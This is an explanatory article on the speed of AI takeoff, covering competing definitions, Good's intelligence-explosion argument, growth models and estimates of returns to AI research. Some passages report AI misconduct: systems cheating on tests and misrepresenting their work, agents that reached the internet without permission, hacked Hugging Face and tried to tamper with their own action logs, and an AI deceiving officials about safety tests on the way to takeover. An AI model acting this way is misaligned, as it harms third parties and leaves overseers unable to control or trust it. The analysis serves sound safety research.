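# The speed of AI takeoff, and whether alignment research and society can keep up

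## What AI takeoff is and why its speed matters

AI takeoff is the transition from AI with roughly human ability to AI with far greater ability. Some writers instead use the word for the economic change from a world where AI has little influence to one that AI has transformed. The speed of takeoff is how long the transition takes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, measure this time from the first AI near human level to AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas, or to a world where AI does almost all economically productive work. They call a takeoff fast if it lasts months, weeks or days, and slow if it lasts years or decades.

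People began to study the speed of AI progress as a separate question because AI can help build AI. If each system helps its developers build a better one, which then helps them more, progress might accelerate until years of advances happen in months. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and an acceleration of that size an intelligence explosion. They disagree mainly about whether the loop would run that fast.

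### How people build AI models

Most of the AI systems in question are large language models, which are programs that take in text, and often images or sound, and produce text, computer code or commands to other software. Each contains a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which are set by training rather than chosen by programmers. During training, a computer feeds the model a passage, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words.

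A later stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into a useful assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and on problems with checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics or programming. The model attempts these problems many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. A training run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by academics and by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

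The quality of the trained model depends on data, compute and algorithms. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train models, run them and test research ideas. It comes from specialised chips in data centres. The algorithms are the structure of the function, the rule for adjusting its numbers and the method of spreading the work over thousands of chips. A better algorithm reaches the same ability with less compute, so it helps a developer in the same way as having more chips.

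AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of improving all this. A researcher has an idea, say a new way to filter the training text, writes the code, trains small models with and without the change, and checks whether any gain holds in larger ones. Engineers keep the chips running together. Other staff build practice tasks for post-training or test the finished model for abilities and faults. Chan and colleagues separate hardware advances (more and better chips) from software advances in data, algorithms, code and the running of research itself. Better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately. Chan and colleagues think AI may automate AI R&D before most other work because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success.

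### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Definitions vary, and forecasts vary with them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. It also reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is presumably due partly to the time respondents expect it to take to put capable machines to work, and partly to the wording of the questions.

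Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the best-known book on it, *Superintelligence* (2014). He suggests that the gap in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence (recounted in Brundage, 2015, *Taking superintelligence seriously*). If so, the human range covers only a small part of the scale, and AI could cross it quickly.

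Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and keep doing so as they grow more capable. Greater capability does not guarantee alignment. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a mind like Einstein's could in principle care only about counting blades of grass. An AI can also follow instructions in a way the person did not intend. Brundage repeats an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI told to keep people safe and happy might entomb them in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

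Present systems fail in more ordinary ways. They sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their own work, as Chan and colleagues note. Training shapes behaviour only indirectly, so developers discover many of these faults by testing and using the finished model, which takes time.

### Good's argument and the dispute over speed

The idea of an intelligence explosion is much older than the technology. According to the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), the computing pioneer Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and eventually take control, and the statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1959. The classic statement of the idea is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965).

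Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition describes the alignment problem. Good still wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

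The argument doesn't establish how fast AI would improve. Each better design might be harder to find than the last, and even a brilliant designer may have to wait for chips, experiments and training runs. If the difficulty grew faster than the designers' ability, improvement would slow down. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and much of the later dispute is about whether he was right to be so certain.

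Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but it concerned when the machine would arrive, not how fast events would move afterwards. Researchers call estimates of when AI will reach a given level "timelines", and distinguish them from takeoff speed. If AI matches people across nearly all intellectual work in 2028 but takes until 2045 to get far beyond them, timelines are short and takeoff is slow. If it reaches human level only in 2060 and is far beyond people within weeks, timelines are long and takeoff is fast. People would then have had decades of general warning but very little time with human-level AI. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case, which it associates with OpenAI, for preferring that AI arrive early and improve gradually.

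Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematical sciences and wrote science fiction, took an extreme view of takeoff speed in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. Progress would then happen on ever shorter time scales, and the human era might end within a month or two, or within a day or two.

Fifteen years later, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question in a long series of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson asks why AI should differ from other tools that help people make better tools. His test case is the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that computers could speed up the making of computer tools. Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse and hypertext in 1968, but it had displaced little by the early 1970s, when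 it lost most of its funding. Hanson argues that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answers that earlier inventions left the inventor unchanged, because people still have the same brains as the first farmers. He argues that an AI able to redesign itself would change the inventor too, and that above some threshold of ability its improvements would lead to runaway growth instead of petering out.

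Bostrom's 2014 book introduced many readers to the possibility of a fast takeoff, and added that a single project might get far enough ahead to impose its goals on the world. Brundage collected early objections. Hanson replied that intelligence is many separate skills that can't all be improved in one place, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that growing complexity might one day stall AI progress. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the researcher Paul Christiano then gave the gradual view its standard form. He argues that someone will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anyone builds AGI itself, and that this earlier version will already transform the world.

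Some of the participants have since shifted their views. Bengio co-wrote the 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, which finds an explosion possible and urges governments to prepare for one. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a potential takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months. This prediction is compatible with the 2018 argument, because progress can be fast without a sudden jump.

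### What depends on the speed

Chan and colleagues think a fast takeoff could bring medical cures and other technologies forward by years or decades. But it would also give people less time to find faults, pass laws and change their minds.

Safety researchers learn a lot from failures. When someone finds a jailbreak, a wording that gets past a model's safeguards, developers can patch it in the next version. This works as long as the failures are survivable and people have time to understand one version before the next replaces it. Chan and colleagues describe an incident that illustrates how long this understanding can take. OpenAI set roughly 1,200 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked into the AI company Hugging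 Face and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. OpenAI published an account in July 2026, and an independent investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research followed in August.

A month or so is fast for an investigation of that kind. But Chan and colleagues also calculate that fully automating AI R&D could make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half, if there were no other bottlenecks. A year's progress at the present rate would then take about five weeks, and the investigators would be reporting on systems a generation out of date. The calculation uses limited data and a simple model. AI might also speed up safety research, but if people took less part in AI R&D, they would have fewer chances to notice problems and would gradually lose the expertise to fix them.

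Cotton-Barratt and Ord add that nobody knows exactly what form powerful AI will take, so some of today's safety work may turn out to be useless. In a slow takeoff, researchers could study something close to the real danger before it fully arrived, which might make their work several times more valuable.

Governments need longer still, because legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. Chan and colleagues warn that these safeguards would come too late if work on them began only once extremely capable AI had arrived. Officials might not even notice when the acceleration begins, because companies use new systems internally first and current reporting rules cover that use poorly. Speed also favours threats that spread by themselves over defences that people must build. AI could help design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but people would still have to manufacture,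 distribute and administer the vaccine while the virus spread. A state might also turn a modest military lead into a decisive one before its rivals or its own institutions could respond. Monitoring would have to speed up too. Sarma and colleagues judge yearly assessments too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s.

AI takeoff has no precedent, and the public takes some of its expectations about it from stories. Theory and fiction about takeoff have been closely linked from early on. Vinge thought science-fiction writers were the first to feel the idea's impact, when they found they could no longer imagine a future beyond it. Smith (2026) observes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that in most of Vinge's own stories, AI becomes godlike almost as soon as it crosses a threshold. In other fiction, robots rebel out of resentment. The Singularity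 Institute, an early AI safety organisation, thought indifference was a more plausible danger than malice, since AI systems might take scarce resources that people need to survive.

People who expect dangerous AI to look like a hateful robot could easily miss the significance of a polite program that cheats on its tests. Others make the opposite mistake of concluding from the clumsiness of present AI that nothing needs preparing, as numerous newspaper pieces did around the time of Brundage's review. In a slow takeoff, people would have a chance to learn from experience and correct both mistakes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine concern spreading until public support for safety work equalled or exceeded support for work on climate change. In a takeoff of a few weeks, people would have to act on whatever they already believed.

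### The position in December 2026

AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that the resulting productivity gains were still too small to set off an intelligence explosion but were probably approaching the level that would. Croxton, in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026), cites experts who say superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he expects it by 2030. The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that no explosion is imminent. Lee and Thompson, in *The five most important debates in AI right now* (2026), treat whether recursive self-improvement will arrive in 2027 as an open question with serious arguments on both sides.

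## How takeoff speed is defined and measured

Forecasters who disagree about how long takeoff will last are sometimes timing different things. One starts counting when AI can do a fifth of the world's mental work, another when it can do all of it. Most of the discussion uses four definitions, three based on the time between levels of AI ability and one based on the world economy.

### Four definitions

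Bostrom measures takeoff speed by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), he calls takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use the words more loosely, so they would call a three-month takeoff fast, while Bostrom would call it moderate.

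*Redefining Fast Takeoff* accepts Bostrom's start and end points but objects to measuring the gap between them in calendar time. If better tools made every computer scientist 100 times as effective, six months of their work would equal fifty years at the old rate. The post proposes counting the useful alignment work that people could do between human-level AI and superintelligence. It suggests only rough measures, such as the number of safety papers published in that time. A reader replied that nobody knows how much work alignment needs, so even an exact count wouldn't show whether there had been enough.

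Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* defines takeoff speed using world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, but even that would be much faster than current growth. World output grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, while doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year.

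Tom Davidson, who studied takeoff for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, measures a period that ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. It starts with AI that could "readily" automate a fifth of all cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends with AI that could readily automate all of them. Cognitive tasks include anything a person could do remotely and anything the brain does, so even plumbing involves some. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within a year if they made them a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does those tasks. Davidson is measuring what AI could do, so organisations need not have adopted it.

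Davidson admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. AI might reach 5% through a few isolated successes such as self-driving cars, and by 50% it might already have transformed the world. At 20%, it could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion, roughly half of which goes to human labour. He focuses on the period before human-level AI because he thinks it matters more to the dispute over takeoff speed than the period after. The measure is hard to apply because the economy has no fixed list of tasks and AI will create new ones. The measured speed also depends on which tasks are counted. In Davidson's simulations, the median takeoff lasts about three years for tasks in the whole economy and more than four for tasks in AI R&D, where automation starts earlier.

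The fourth definition comes from the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) follows a company that is trying to build AGI and tracks these milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** AI that can replace the company's entire coding staff.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** AI that can do all of the company's AI R&D, with judgement about research as good as the top human researcher's.
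- **Superintelligent AI Researcher:** AI that exceeds the company's top researcher by twice as much as the top researcher exceeds the median one.
- **Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Artificial superintelligence:** AI that exceeds the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

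Takeoff is the time between two AI capability milestones. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes it as running from full coding automation to superintelligence. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) starts it later, at the Superhuman AI Researcher, and treats everything before that as a question of timelines rather than takeoff.

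The milestones have also changed. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* began with a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the job of the best human coder faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defined the Automated Coder milestone as the point where the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines the Superhuman AI Researcher as roughly the point where a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. These definitions avoid arguments about what counts as a task, but a company may never face the choice, so outsiders would have to guess what it would do. The later milestones are even harder to judge, because "twice as much" requires a scale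 of ability that nobody has agreed on. The AI Futures Project calls its conversion from research ability to general ability very rough.

### Speed, continuity and concentration

People often use "fast takeoff" to mean three things at once: that AI improves quickly, that it improves in a sudden jump, and that one project gets far ahead of all the others. Each can happen without the other two.

Progress is continuous if AI ability stays close to its earlier trend, even when that trend is getting steeper. It is discontinuous if ability jumps well above what the trend predicted. Continuous progress can still be fast. The blogger Scott Alexander compares it to Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but you still wouldn't want to ski down it. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute (compute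 multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) as AI able to do 20% of them. If developers closed that gap over four years, effective compute could grow a steady tenfold each year, without a jump, and people would have only those four years to adjust.

A jump can also be followed by a slow takeoff, such as when a new method suddenly brings AI to human level but is then very hard to improve. Whether there is a jump depends on the measure. The compute used in training could rise smoothly while the number of jobs AI can do jumps, for instance because most jobs need one skill that AI acquires late.

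Concentration is how far the leading project is ahead of its rivals. A takeoff of a few months might happen at five companies in parallel if they share methods or copy each other quickly, while one of twenty years might happen inside a single state monopoly. None of the four definitions measures concentration, although the AI Futures Project's milestones describe events at one company and would be easiest to apply there.

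### Three imaginary takeoffs

The definitions conflict when applied to the same events, as three invented cases show. Each case needs some assumed dates, because a statement such as "output doubled in four years" doesn't determine when AI reached any particular level.

In the **hidden explosion** scenario, AI goes from human level to superintelligence in six months inside one company, while world output hardly changes. AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks two years before it reaches human level, and all of the company's coding three months before.

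In the **boom** scenario, world output grows by 19% a year, doubling over four years, and then doubles again in the fifth year. AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks at the start, all coding after three years, and all cognitive tasks after four. It is superintelligent after five years.

In the **early jump** scenario, within a week, a discovery takes AI from being able to do less than 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. Superintelligence follows thirty years later. Businesses adopt the new AI gradually, and economic growth rises to 8% a year.

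| Definition | Hidden explosion | Boom | Early jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 6 months (moderate) | 1 year (moderate) | 30 years (slow) |
| Christiano | No result yet | Slow | No result yet |
| Davidson | 2 years | 4 years | 1 week |
| AI Futures Project, from Automated Coder to superintelligence | 9 months | 2 years | 30 years |

The definitions disagree most about the early jump. It is the slowest of the three takeoffs for Bostrom, who counts only the time after human-level AI, and the fastest for Davidson, who counts only the time before it. Davidson also requires enough copies of the new AI to replace everyone, so his figure would be longer than a week if the world had too few chips to run them.

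Christiano's test gives no result for the early jump, because 8% growth doubles output every nine years, so neither the four-year nor the one-year doubling occurs. It also gives no result for the hidden explosion during the six months when people would most want one. The eventual result would depend on what happened afterwards. If the company released its AI and output doubled within a year, the takeoff would count as fast. If regulators slowed adoption and output first doubled over four years, the same takeoff would count as slow, but that result would come years after the explosion had ended.

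The boom narrowly passes Christiano's test. He adds that an eight-year doubling should also come before the first two-year doubling. On year-end figures, the first two-year doubling starts at the end of the third year. If growth was 3% before the boom, output had risen by only about 95% in the preceding eight years, so the boom fails this second version. Few people would call the boom gradual either, since its growth rate jumps from 19% to 100% from one year to the next.

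### Why a "slow" takeoff can bring more change sooner

Christiano's use of "slow" confuses people because he thinks AI affects the world more, and earlier, in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. This makes sense if superintelligence arrives on the same date in both cases, say 2040. In a fast takeoff, output grows by 3% a year until then, so the economy grows 13% between 2035 and 2039. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI doubles the economy over those four years, so superintelligence arrives in a world that AI has already changed a great deal and where people have seen powerful systems at work.

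Yudkowsky rejects the comparison in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a record of his comments on Christiano's essay and their later conversation. He says that the date of superintelligence isn't fixed, since it depends on how AI ability grows, and that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects at a later date. He has a point, because "sooner" in Christiano's argument means sooner relative to superintelligence, which doesn't tell us much about whether the upheaval starts in 2030 or 2050. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that people will predictably take "slow" to mean longer timelines, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

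Steady growth in AI can produce a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. The AI part can grow for years while it is too small to affect the total. Suppose it starts at 0.1% of world output and quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3%. After three years total output is up by only 16%. A one-year doubling of total output begins about four and a half years in, several months before any four-year doubling is complete. Takeoff therefore counts as fast, although the AI part grew at the same rate throughout. The assumed rate is close to the AI Futures Project's December 2025 figure for revenue growth at the leading AI companies, about 4.1 times a year. Few industries keep up such growth for long, but the example shows that the test's result depends partly on how small AI's share of the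 economy was at the start.

### Whether economic output is a good measure

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, checked whether a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be unprecedented. It used historical estimates of world output to see whether each doubling that took n years came after an earlier doubling that took 4n years or less.

AI Impacts found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the thousand years from 4000 to 3000 BC, and it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 to 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, and there is no record of an earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or less. At the growth rate just before 10,000 BC, a doubling would have taken around 45,000 years. The evidence for this earlier exception is thinner. The Industrial Revolution is not an exception, because slower doublings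 came before it.

The economy has perhaps had two fast takeoffs, and in both the "fast" doubling took a thousand years or more. These results depend on estimates of output before writing existed, for dates thousands of years apart, and changing the estimate for one date could remove one of these cases or add another. AI Impacts also marked the supporting spreadsheet as temporarily wrong a month after publication. The study is decent evidence that growth usually speeds up in stages, but its few uncertain exceptions are weak evidence of how often growth speeds up without them.

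Daniel Kokotajlo, the study's corresponding author and now a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, doubts that economic output is the right measure. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. Mowshowitz lists this separately from a visible AI takeover. Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return could come years before AI raises economic growth. Advances in AI would cause both, but perhaps different advances, with different delays.

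He gives several ways this might happen. The skills needed to win a political or military struggle might be easier to develop than the skills needed to speed up the whole economy. Automating most jobs requires AI that is cheaper than human workers, whereas one very capable system could steer a political faction even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Faster growth also needs new factories and products, which take years to build and test. An AI with bad goals might only have to persuade officials that its safety tests had gone well. Rival powers might keep their best systems secret instead of selling them.

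Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world economic growth did not pick up much until around 1850. A critic replied that the change was visible earlier in the countries leading it. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, already fast for the time, and by 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported him less than he had thought. The exchange suggests that figures for the leading countries would give earlier warning than world figures.

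Yudkowsky goes further and expects economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. He thinks regulation and slow institutions will keep even impressive inventions from increasing output noticeably. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval and manufacture still take months. If he is right, Christiano's test would never detect a takeoff.

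Output is also technically hard to measure because the result depends on which goods statisticians count. If AI made half of a fixed basket of goods ten times cheaper, the whole basket would cost 55% of its old price. If it made the same half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket would still cost just over 50%, so the figures would barely reflect an enormous difference in what AI can do.

Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by the conditions before the point of no return. He asks whether smaller failures give warning, the important AI systems differ from one another, people are alarmed, several projects are close to the lead, and the world is already changing in strange ways. These conditions are closer to what people want to know about takeoff. But they are hard to score, observers could easily disagree about them, and some may hold while others don't.

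Economic output is a practical measure because governments already publish it and nobody has to decide what counts as human-level AI. It also reflects how people have used AI, which is better evidence than a model's test scores of whether society has had practice living with powerful systems. A four-year doubling would be strong evidence that AI had become important to ordinary life before the most extreme changes, but the absence of one would be much weaker evidence that it hadn't. In an explosion like the hidden one above, the earliest signs would be in the company's own records of how much of its research AI was doing and how quickly its models were improving.

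## How AI that improves AI could accelerate progress

Later writers have split Good's argument for an intelligence explosion into steps that people can check separately. The version that economists and AI researchers now discuss most has these steps:

1. AI becomes able to do AI research.
2. Developers run many copies of the AI. Each gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more copies, so the research workforce grows as AI improves.
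3. The workforce grows fast enough to outrun the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.
4. Each improvement therefore takes less time than the last, and progress accelerates.

Most of the dispute is about whether the workforce would grow fast enough.

### The premises

AI already does some AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, although they still fail some debugging problems that experienced people can solve. The simplest arguments that AI could accelerate its own progress assume it can do all the research, since any task left to people could hold up the rest.

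An AI research workforce could grow quickly because developers can copy a trained model, and running a copy takes far less compute than training the model did. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company, OpenAI, could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. Chan and colleagues divide that by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models generated in one set of AI research tests, in runs of up to eight hours, which they count as one researcher's working day.

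This calculation assumes that AI as good as an expert would need no more computation to run than today's models. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, considers a less favourable case, in which the first such AI needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, though they would do more as the AI became more efficient.

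Meanwhile, new ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom and other economists found that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development needed substantially more research effort to sustain the same rate of progress. Researchers can discover each idea only once, and they tend to discover the easy ones first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of improvements that AI developers have already made and can't make again: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

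Rising difficulty slows progress, but it doesn't necessarily prevent acceleration. Forethought illustrates the effect of rising difficulty with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months. In this example, progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

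Now suppose that the second doubling takes three papers instead of six, and the third takes four and a half. Ideas are still getting harder to find, but the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. If this went on forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, and efficiency would become infinite. The dividing line between progress that speeds up and progress that slows down is where each doubling takes exactly twice as much research as the one before.

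### Chalmers's version

Chalmers (2010) makes a philosophical argument in *The Singularity* that people will build "AI", meaning machines of at least average human intelligence, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban intervenes. With the same exception, he argues that AI will lead to "AI+", machines more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and that AI+ will lead to "AI++", machines at least as far above that person in intelligence as that person is above a mouse.

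Chalmers expects AI+ to follow AI because people can usually improve the methods they use to build software. Human reproduction also produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't refine it to have ever cleverer children.

Getting from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence rises more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if a 10% gain makes possible only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above the starting point. The thesis could also fail because more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Chalmers thinks that denying the thesis is perhaps the most promising way to resist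 his argument.

Chalmers says his argument holds even if intelligence is not a single thing, because it works for any ability, such as programming, that helps a system make successors with more of the same ability. Other abilities would also grow, but only if they were linked to that one. He finds such a link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

Chalmers allows decades for each step beyond human level, so even someone who accepts his whole argument could expect a slow takeoff. Thorstad (2022) rejects the argument itself in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He holds that the defences by Chalmers and Bostrom rest on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. This disagreement is hard to settle by philosophy alone, because the proportionality thesis concerns how much further progress a given amount of progress makes possible, a quantity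 that economists have a model for estimating.

### The standard growth model

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how other researchers have adapted it to AI. The central equation is:

rate of change of A = d × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. In most AI versions, it is the efficiency of software, meaning how much work AI does with a given amount of compute.
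- L is the amount of research labour.
- d is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda) is how much it helps to add researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Jones sets it at 1 or less, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 41% faster.
- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves. It is greater than 0.

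Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, d × L^λ ÷ A^β. With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as A rises. Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to a growing population, which kept supplying more researchers.

Once AI does the research, the amount of labour no longer depends on the population. It equals the compute used to run AI researchers, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software:

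L = C × A

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

rate of change of A = d × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Better software now adds researchers, which raises the exponent by λ, but it also uses up ideas, which lowers the exponent by β. Compute can stay fixed, so any acceleration comes from software alone.

If the exponent 1+λ−β is below 1, software keeps improving but its percentage growth rate falls. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, with the same percentage gain every year. Above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, and A reaches infinity on a particular date.

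As an example, suppose that A is growing at a rate that would triple it in a year. This is how things stand after 1.64 years, depending on the exponent:

| Exponent | Software efficiency compared with the start | Growth rate compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 times | About half |
| 1 | 6 times | The same |
| 1.5 | 100 times | 10 times |

With an exponent of 1.5, the asymptote comes after 2 ÷ ln 3, or about 1.82, years. The growth rate at any moment is the starting rate divided by the fraction of that period remaining. The rate has only doubled by the halfway point, but it reaches ten times its starting value when 90% of the period has passed, with nine or ten weeks left.

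Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to become infinitely capable. Some physical or practical limit would stop the process first. The curve could still describe progress for a long time, much as exponential growth describes the size of a bacterial population until the food runs out.

Feedback alone is not enough to produce such a curve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that most technologies have feedback loops, because today's output helps make tomorrow's. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean that AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute, and reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. In the model above, an exponent greater than 1 produces both.

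Writers use the letter r for two different numbers in this model. Ord uses it for the exponent, 1+λ−β. Chan and colleagues, Forethought and most others use it for the ratio λ ÷ β, which they call the returns to research. Both numbers are above 1 only when λ is greater than β, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates. But they usually differ when λ and β are not equal. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, for example, the exponent is 1.3 and the ratio is 2. The published estimates of r below are all for the ratio.

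### Estimates of the returns to research

The ratio r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the total research people have put into it. In Forethought's example, r is about 0.6 when the doublings slow down and 1.7 when they speed up. Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing past software progress with the growth of human research.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, did this for three branches of AI, measuring research by the number of published papers. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate is 1.89 for language models, with a 90% range of 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09. The range is widest for reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, at 0.38 to 2.71.

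To calculate the tenfold speed-up for full automation, Chan and colleagues average over the three branches and set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. Each doubling of software then takes about 76% as long as the one before. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, by which point the growth rate has risen more than tenfold.

A λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, and Jones assumed that λ could not exceed 1. Tadepalli explains that historical data show the ratio of λ to β more directly than either number alone. If λ is 1 and the ratio stays the same, the 17 months become about 23. This difference matters much less than the uncertainty about whether r is above 1.

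Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are weak. Counting papers about language misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the shortcuts between layers in modern language models, called residual connections, which owe a lot to computer vision research. They also tried measuring research by the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute spending since late 2022. Their figures imply an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. That measure leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so the true value could be higher.

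Chan and colleagues list other possible errors that could make estimates of r too high or too low. Compute grew rapidly throughout the period, and some software improvements work well only in very large models. Gains that seem to come from clever research may therefore have depended on more chips, and r would then be lower with fixed compute. But most estimates also leave out improvements in post-training and are based on the assumption that many mediocre researchers can substitute for one brilliant one. Correcting those two errors would raise r.

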